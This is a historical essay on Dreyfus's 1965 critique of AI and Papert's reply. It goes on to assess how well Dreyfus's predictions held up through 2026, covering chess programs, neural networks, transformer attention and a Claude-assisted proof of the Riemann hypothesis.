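These are good corrections, but researchers could also use the argument from specialization to defend a field that really had stalled, because outsiders could never tell whether it had. Papert therefore needed evidence that programs were improving, and he relied mainly on chess for it.

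### Bigger machines and four barriers

Papert pointed out that even if the early programs had failed because their tasks were too much for the computers of the day, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might still succeed. Dreyfus never considered this possibility, and drew conclusions about all digital computers from what Papert called the "puny machines" of the first decade. Papert joked that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous".

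A program that examines every possible move gains little depth from a faster machine. With 30 legal moves a turn, a machine a million times faster can look only about four moves further ahead, because 30<sup>4</sup> is 810,000. But a program can use the extra speed selectively. Richard Greenblatt's chess program at MIT could consider every legal move for the first few turns and only the plausible ones after that. Papert concluded that how much a program must prune its search is a matter of degree and depends on the available computing capacity.

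Capacity mattered even more for a robot that could see and use tools. It would need to know about shadows, perspective, stability and much else, perhaps more than one programmer could supply with one IBM 7094. Papert distinguished four barriers that such a project might face:

- **Turing barriers** are absolute, because no finite machine can do the task.
- **Theory barriers** come from what researchers do not yet know.
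- **Economic barriers** stop people from carrying out ideas that might need a hundred years of programmers' time, or a memory of a billion bits (about 125 megabytes).
- **People barriers** come from the shortage of talented researchers.

Dreyfus thought intelligent robots faced a Turing barrier. "Romantic" researchers, who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected or self-organizing machines, saw only a theory barrier. Papert thought both Dreyfus and the romantics were treating intelligence as a special property of the brain. He thought it came from knowledge and operations on that knowledge, so an intelligent system would have to be large, and the main obstacles to building one would be money and people.

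He found it almost perverse that Dreyfus, who thought the task infinitely difficult, attached any importance to the failure of very small experiments. All the programs Dreyfus discussed had taken less work than developing a new programming language. This is a strong reply to the claim of stagnation. But if the experiments were too small for their failures to matter, their successes could not have been strong evidence either, which was Dreyfus's original complaint about the forecasts.

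### Twenty moves ahead in checkers

Dreyfus had explained the success of Arthur Samuel's checkers program by saying that in checkers "one can explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Papert took seven as a plausible average for the number of legal moves a turn. Looking twenty moves ahead then means examining

7<sup>20</sup> ≈ 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> sequences.

At a million sequences a second, a single move would take about 2,500 years. Papert assumed only five moves a turn and still calculated that a game would last for centuries. Huston Smith, another MIT professor, had repeated the claim on Dreyfus's authority.

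Dreyfus may have meant only that a program can occasionally follow a line that far, when one forced capture leads to another. Chess also has long forced sequences, so this does not separate the two games. The possibility of perfect play does not separate them either, because the best known perfect strategy for checkers required generating every sequence to the end of the game, which no real computer could do.

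This weakens Dreyfus's distinction between simple and complex formal activities. The remaining evidence for it was that checkers programs played better than chess programs. Papert thought this might be partly because Samuel had put more work into checkers than any equally gifted programmer had put into chess.

### The game against MacHack

Greenblatt was a good chess player as well as a programmer. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, he looked at a chess program that Alan Kotok and other MIT students had written, decided he could do better, and added fifty heuristics based on his knowledge of the game. In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play the resulting program, MacHack VI, and Dreyfus lost.

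SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the game alongside a phrase from the RAND paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact, not made a prediction. His full sentence supports him, since it begins "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess" and then notes that Simon's deadline was two years away. But elsewhere in the paper Dreyfus did predict that significant developments in an area that included chess would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer.

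Even the statement of fact is doubtful. The Computer History Museum reports that Kotok's program could beat amateurs by 1962, although it does not say how good those amateurs were. Dreyfus did not mention Kotok's program in his review of chess programs.

Papert thought the game left Dreyfus with a dilemma. If MacHack was not a significant advance, the boundary that Dreyfus called near might lie beyond what most people can do. If MacHack was a significant advance, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary had failed.

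The game is weak evidence of how well MacHack played, because Dreyfus was a poor player. He called himself a rank amateur, and a chess coach who went over the moves in *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017) judged him "simply a beginner". The program's tournament record is better evidence. *Chess for All Ages* (2017) gives its provisional US rating as 1338 in June 1967 and 1493 later that year. For comparison, one of its first tournament opponents was rated 2163. MacHack therefore played at the level of a middling amateur, far below a champion but clearly better than the programs Dreyfus had described.

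The game also shows that a machine could beat a human player without noticing what matters on a chessboard the way people do. Papert compared the part of the program that picked out plausible moves to what Dreyfus called zeroing in, though he warned against taking the analogy too literally. A win over a beginner could not show whether the same method would work against a master, and it had no bearing on language.

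In his 1972 book, Dreyfus admitted that MacHack was "reasonably competent" and that the computer was now "at best a class C amateur". He added that it had lost all its tournament games in the past two years and seemed to have reached saturation. He called this "just what one would expect" given the limitations of digital computers, so this time he was offering an explanation as well as stating a fact.

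Later accounts have also been unfair to Dreyfus. CASTAC, a blog on the anthropology of science and technology, says he believed that a computer could not beat even a child. The RAND paper reports only that a ten-year-old had beaten one program.

### Did Simon hide the difficulties?

Papert was angriest about what he saw as attacks on people's honesty. Dreyfus had written that Newell, Shaw and Simon "kept silent" while their chess program was losing, and that Simon then published an article in October 1962 that gave the impression the chess forecast had almost come true.

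According to Papert, Dreyfus had misunderstood the article. Simon had tested whether people, not a computer, could find winning combinations by following a set of rules, which he called a "program" by analogy. The positions came from the middle of the game, not from the end as Dreyfus thought, and in four places Simon mentioned the restriction to moves that give check. A paper of February 1963, four months after the article, described the existing chess programs as mediocre.

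The RAND paper confirms much of this defense. A few pages after the accusation, Dreyfus quotes the "mediocre" verdict and attributes it to Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves. On the next page he praises Newell's December 1962 review for "a candor rare in the field". He could not fairly accuse the three men of hiding what he had learned from their publications.

But Papert did not account for the whole delay. The program lost to the ten-year-old in October 1960, and Papert cited nothing from the next two years that corrected the optimism of 1958. The evidence suggests slowness to admit a disappointment more than concealment. Dreyfus nevertheless repeated the accusation almost word for word in 1972.

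Dreyfus had also quoted Norbert Wiener's claim about chess machines without the next sentence, in which Wiener said that when they go wrong they "commit absurdities". Papert found a similar cut in the story of the triangle proof, where Dreyfus had left out Ashby's remark that the proof was simple enough to write in about three lines. Papert added that Gelernter's papers did not mention this theorem. Minsky had proposed a set of rules for geometry in 1956, and people working through them by hand had found the proof before anyone wrote a program, but others credited it to a machine when they retold the story.

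The full quotation from Ashby helps Papert less than he thought, because Ashby went on to say that the proof settled forever whether a machine can produce something new. The proof went back to Pappus, and on Papert's own account no machine had discovered it. The quotation is therefore an excellent example of overselling for Dreyfus to use, although Papert was right that Ashby did not work on AI programs himself.

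### Lunch with Dreyfus

The press liked the paper. In June 1966, The New Yorker called it "a lovely paper" and summarized its answer to Simon's forecasts as "computers can't, and won't". The item is preserved in Afflictor's *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play A Stupid Game*.

AI researchers took the paper personally. Simon said he resented "the RAND name attached to that garbage". When Dreyfus complained about the newsletter, Simon replied that people "bitten by your sharp-toothed prose" were likely to bite back, and advised him to recover his sense of humor. Minsky said that philosophical critics like Dreyfus misunderstood the field and "should be ignored". Dreyfus recalled that his MIT colleagues in AI did not dare to be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the conversation program ELIZA, was the exception. He disagreed with Dreyfus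 but made a point of eating with him in public because he thought the others were behaving childishly.

The 1972 book drew a few critical reviews from AI researchers and little else. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote a history of the field, asked why they had not made more effort to contradict Dreyfus if he was so wrong. In 1983 another sceptic, reviewing for The New York Review of Books, quoted Simon's claim that there were already machines that think, learn and create as a reason to distrust a new round of promises.

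Some researchers took up Dreyfus's ideas. Brey names Terry Winograd, whose program SHRDLU, one of the successes of symbolic AI, had moved simulated blocks in response to typed commands. Winograd and Fernando Flores later argued that computer systems should be designed around the human world in which people use them. At MIT, Philip Agre and David Chapman built programs that could act toward a goal without representing it explicitly. Dreyfus approved of the idea but objected that their program did not learn. Brey sees a similar approach in Rodney Brooks's robot Cog, which was meant to develop intelligence by physically interacting with its surroundings.

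Brey also says that Minsky and John McCarthy, another founder of the field, admitted that Dreyfus had influenced their research, but he gives no examples. McCorduck, by contrast, had the impression that the field had changed piecemeal, in response to its own problems, and owed nothing to Dreyfus. Dreyfus's own account of the neural network revival supports her impression. He compared himself and his brother to Charlie Chaplin in *Modern Times*, who comes out of a manhole holding a red flag just as a crowd of revolutionaries arrives.

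In his 1993 history of AI, Daniel Crevier wrote that time had proved some of Dreyfus's comments accurate and perceptive, and that researchers might have acted on them much earlier if he had been less aggressive. Dreyfus's tone gave them an excuse not to listen. But it is hard to say what a politer paper would have led them to do, since in 1965 Dreyfus had no method to offer anyone trying to build a machine that was intelligent in its own right.

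## Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh's case study, and how the predictions have fared

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, drew on a collection of 257 AI predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. These dates looked little better than guesses. Among dates up to 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' predictions and 27 for non-experts'. Over a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future. The three researchers then examined five famous cases in detail, including "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence".

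### The method and the verdict on Dreyfus

Armstrong and colleagues count any statement about future AI as a prediction if evidence could show it to be false. They distinguish four types. The first is a prediction of a date or an outcome. A scenario is a claim that one thing will follow if another happens, and a plan is a claim that a course of action will reach a goal. The fourth type, "issues and metastatements", covers claims about problems with an approach or about the whole field, including claims that something is impossible.

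They also list six ways of arriving at a prediction. A causal model works from causes to effects, as in physics. A non-causal model extends a trend without explaining it, as people do with Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a computer chip. The outside view predicts a case from the record of similar cases. The other three are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement. Anyone assessing an old prediction should ignore later events and the author's later explanations of what it meant.

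Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh classify Dreyfus's paper under "issues and metastatements" and find that he used the outside view, non-expert judgement and philosophical arguments. His outside view was based on the pattern of early success and later disappointment that he saw across the field.

Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh call Dreyfus's predictions "astoundingly prescient" for 1965. He was right that the optimism would fade, that decent chess programs were a long way off and that computers would have trouble with ambiguous language. They add that he was often right for the right reasons. His main fault was pushing his predictions to extremes by suggesting that digital computers were near the limit of what they could do and that intelligent machines would have to be non-digital. By 2014 digital computers could beat everyone at chess, translate most passages understandably and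 win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which depends on ambiguous clues.

Even so, Armstrong and colleagues think readers in 1965 had good grounds to doubt Dreyfus. He was an outsider who contradicted the experts, and his claims rested mainly on his own judgement. They conclude that computer scientists should have been less certain, and should at least have accepted that he might be right and watched whether the cycle of excitement and stalling continued. They also conclude that philosophers can contribute useful ideas to AI, a point they do not consider self-evident.

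### The contrast with Dartmouth

Their contrasting case is the 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth conference, written by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. The four proposed that ten men work for two months on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". They expected a significant advance on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form concepts or improve themselves.

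Armstrong and colleagues call this a plan, backed by expert judgement and an implicit outside view. The organizers were used to making simple models of complex problems and refining them until they worked, and intelligence looked like another problem of that kind. In their proposal, they broke the work into parts and recognized that exhaustive search was inefficient. Armstrong and colleagues write that the proposal should, by any reasonable measure, have been more reliable than Dreyfus's paper, but that the reality was "completely opposite".

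This makes the proposal sound more trustworthy than it was. Armstrong had posted an earlier version of the discussion online as *AI prediction case study 1*, where a commenter pointed out that the proposal resembled an industrial project estimate, with a stated scope, workforce and schedule. Planners often adjust such estimates to fit the deadline and the budget, so there was reason to doubt this one even in 1955.

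Armstrong and colleagues also criticize the content of the Dartmouth proposal because nobody had completed its tasks by 2014, although the organizers had promised only a significant advance on one or more of the problems. Twelve years later, machines use language fluently and solve problems that only people could solve before. The Dartmouth conjecture looks much better than it did in 2014, although this didn't happen quite as the organizers imagined, because machines learned these abilities through training without anyone having to describe them precisely first.

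### How far to trust the verdict

Armstrong and colleagues tried to read Dreyfus without hindsight, but they already knew how his predictions had turned out when they chose his paper. They acknowledge that outsiders' predictions are usually wrong. A single successful prediction, picked from an unknown number of failed ones, is weak evidence about whether to listen to the next outsider.

They also did not score his claims one by one, as they did for the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They split the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them in random order. Of the 531 ratings, 42% were "true" or "weakly true". Reviews that Kurzweil had commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. The gap is wide enough that it matters who does the scoring, and only the three researchers assessed Dreyfus's predictions.

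Scoring Dreyfus's claims separately would also have shown which of his methods worked. The outside view supported his correct forecast of slow progress. He relied on philosophical argument to claim that digital computers were the wrong kind of machine, and Armstrong and colleagues say he overreached there. Philosophy did help him see that ambiguity would be a problem, but it was less useful for judging whether anyone could overcome such difficulties. The lesson about philosophers needs that qualification.

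Armstrong and colleagues give a confusing account of Dreyfus's expertise. They write that there was "absolutely nothing to suggest familiarity with artificial intelligence" in his background, and a page later that he seemed very knowledgeable about work in the field. Perhaps the first remark refers to his career and the second to his text. Readers in 1965 had the text, so they had less reason to dismiss him than his career alone would suggest. Armstrong and colleagues also find no sign of expertise in theories of mind, a subject he taught at MIT.

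Some experts shared Dreyfus's doubts. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a 1961 panel discussion in which Shannon said that translation and pattern recognition might require "a different type of computer than any we have today". Shannon was one of the Dartmouth organizers, and Dreyfus quoted the same remarks to support his own view. In the same discussion, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, told McCarthy that he was "not at all converted" to a more optimistic view. In a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists that Muehlhauser dates to 1972, 42% thought human-level AI was more than 50 years away.

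Muehlhauser suspected that Dreyfus's critics were right until he read the 1965 paper, which he found "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons". He guessed that it would have persuaded him at the time, but admitted that he could never know what it was like to read it without knowing the next 50 years of AI. His review is a useful second opinion, but it has the same hindsight problem as the 2014 case study. He also already knew that study's verdict, and he left a detailed scoring for later.

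He disagrees with Armstrong and colleagues about the overreach. He thinks Dreyfus was careless with language and often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with symbolic methods. This reading would excuse much of what Dreyfus wrote, but it is hard to reconcile with his call for "non-digital automata".

Someone who answers "never" to every question about AI will look wise for as long as progress is slow. Similarly, if 75% of the cases in a data set belong to class A, a program that always answers "A" is right 75% of the time without having learned anything. A fair test of Dreyfus's foresight would compare many predictions with fixed deadlines against the simple rule that nothing will happen, but he set almost no deadlines. In 1965, though, he expected further progress on simple formal tasks, so he did not answer "never" to everything.

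### Dreyfus's claims against the record to 2026

In the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) went through Dreyfus's requirements for pattern recognition one by one and argued that neural networks meet them. He judged that networks outperformed people in three of the four fields Dreyfus had reviewed, all except problem solving.

That exception is now out of date, at least in mathematics. Armstrong and colleagues had used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as their example of a problem whose solution date can't be predicted because it needs new insight. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's language model, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million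 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

| Dreyfus's claim in 1965 | Record by late 2026 | Kind of program |
|---|---|---|
| Chess: "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot" | Wrong. Programs have long beaten the best human players | Large-scale search, later combined with neural networks |
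| Language: digital computers lack the ambiguity tolerance that translation needs | Wrong. Language models translate ordinary prose and know which pen holds a toy box | Neural networks trained on text |
| Patterns: digital computers cannot recognize varied and distorted ones | Wrong. Software reads print in many typefaces and recognizes faces | Neural networks trained on images |
| Mathematics: computers can do harder proofs only to a small extent | Wrong. Claude and Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis | A neural network, with a rule-based program to check the proof |
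| Everyday activities in indeterminate situations are "totally intractable" | Partly wrong. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but robots lag well behind people at general housework | Neural networks combined with maps and hand-written code |

Dreyfus qualified the chess claim on the next page, calling the difficulty "only a practical objection", so the result refutes a forecast about engineering, not a claim about what is possible in principle. But it also counts against his reasons for the forecast. Shannon had argued that brute force would produce a weak player at best, but *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) attributes the success of chess programs mainly to brute-force computation. AlphaZero, a later program that learned chess with a neural network, is closer to what Dreyfus described. Wollowski compares the way its network picks out promising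 moves to a human player's zeroing in, though he notes that the program still considers several orders of magnitude more positions than an expert does.

Dreyfus came close to describing how computers would come to handle language. He wrote that the only way to make a computer that could understand and translate a language was "to program it to learn about the world". Wollowski argues that ChatGPT's makers did this by training it on a very large amount of public writing. But Dreyfus did not expect learning to solve the problem, because he thought that learning a language already required the human abilities that computers lacked. Following Wittgenstein, he argued that a child who hears "brown" while someone points at a table can't tell whether the word means the color, the shape or the table itself, unless the child shares some of the teacher's goals and activities. Language models have learned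 to use such words from text, without sharing a teacher's goals or activities.

Dreyfus recommended a partnership between people and machines, and he expected the person to supply the insight and the machine to work out the details. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis began as this kind of partnership, with Levent Alpöge guiding the approach. But Alpöge said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

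Dreyfus's pessimism has held up best for physical tasks, although he gave them little attention in 1965. The difficulty of these tasks fits Moravec's paradox, that reasoning takes relatively little computation while perception and movement take an enormous amount. Armstrong and colleagues mention the paradox when discussing Dartmouth.

### Do neural networks confirm Dreyfus or refute him?

Part of the record supports Dreyfus. Language models use none of the parsers, logical forms or methods of representing knowledge that dominated AI in the late twentieth century, according to *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) credits Dreyfus with dismantling symbolic AI and presents deep learning (the training of large neural networks) as a way around the problem he identified. In this account, a method called attention lets a network pick out relevant features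 without an endless series of rules about relevance.

Attention is a step in the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. The network represents each word as lists of numbers. To interpret "pen" in Bar-Hillel's story, it multiplies a list for "pen" by a list for another word, entry by entry, and adds the products. The total, called a dot product, measures how relevant the other word is. In a simplified case, suppose "toy" scores 2, "box" scores 1 and "the" scores 0. The network raises the number *e*, about 2.718, to the power of each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The network then mixes information from the three words in those proportions.

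Training sets the numbers that produce these scores, so no programmer has to decide in advance which cues are essential. The network repeats the process through many layers, revising its representations of the words as it goes. It avoids the circle Dreyfus thought a computer could not escape, because it never has to fix one word's meaning completely before working on the next.

*The Metaphysics We Train* nevertheless argues that neural networks fall into a new trap, "optimization as ontology", because they reduce context to distances they can calculate and compute relevance without caring about anything. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reads Dreyfus as a critic of both symbolic AI and neural networks. It attributes hallucination, the production of fluent but false statements, to the design of systems that imitate the relations between words but have no stake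 in a world.

These arguments have moved some way from the 1965 paper. Dreyfus set aside the question of whether robots could fall in love or be conscious, and asked only what a digital computer could be programmed to do. An argument that computers do not care about anything has no bearing on that question unless it predicts something they will fail at. The argument about hallucination does suggest such a prediction, which is that false statements will persist as long as the design stays the same. The Riemann proof counts against expecting those false statements to rule out reliable work, though it was the proof checker that guaranteed each step was correct.

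The case against Dreyfus starts with the fact that these networks run on digital computers. Each multiplication in the example above is a separate, definite operation, yet together such operations can handle an ambiguous sentence. This refutes his statement that digital computers lack ambiguity tolerance "by definition". In the remarks Dreyfus quoted, Shannon had imagined a computer in which "single components do not carry out simple, easily described functions". This fairly describes a neural network, in which a single weight usually means little by itself. Such a network can run as a program on a digital computer, although Dreyfus concluded that the machine Shannon imagined would have to be entirely different from one.

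The effect of scale also counts against Dreyfus, a possibility that Papert's objection about capacity had left open. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes early neural networks as able to learn from data but limited in scale and in their impact on language. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 "Bitter Lesson", that general methods that use more computation eventually win by a large margin. The IBM 701, designed by one of the Dartmouth organizers, had about 9 kilobytes of memory. Muehlhauser notes that a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times as fast as the 701's successor, the IBM 704. In 1963 Shannon wrote that the largest simulated networks had a few thousand nerve cells and that a human brain had about ten billion. Dreyfus granted that only experiment could show how far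 faster machines would extend what was possible, but he took a slowdown of a few years as a sign that the limit might be near.

Papert was right about capacity, but he expected programmers to supply the knowledge and had little sympathy for the "romantics" and their self-organizing machines. In 1969 he and Minsky published a book proving that simple neural networks had serious limitations. According to a textbook history that Muehlhauser cites, funding for neural network research soon fell to almost nothing.
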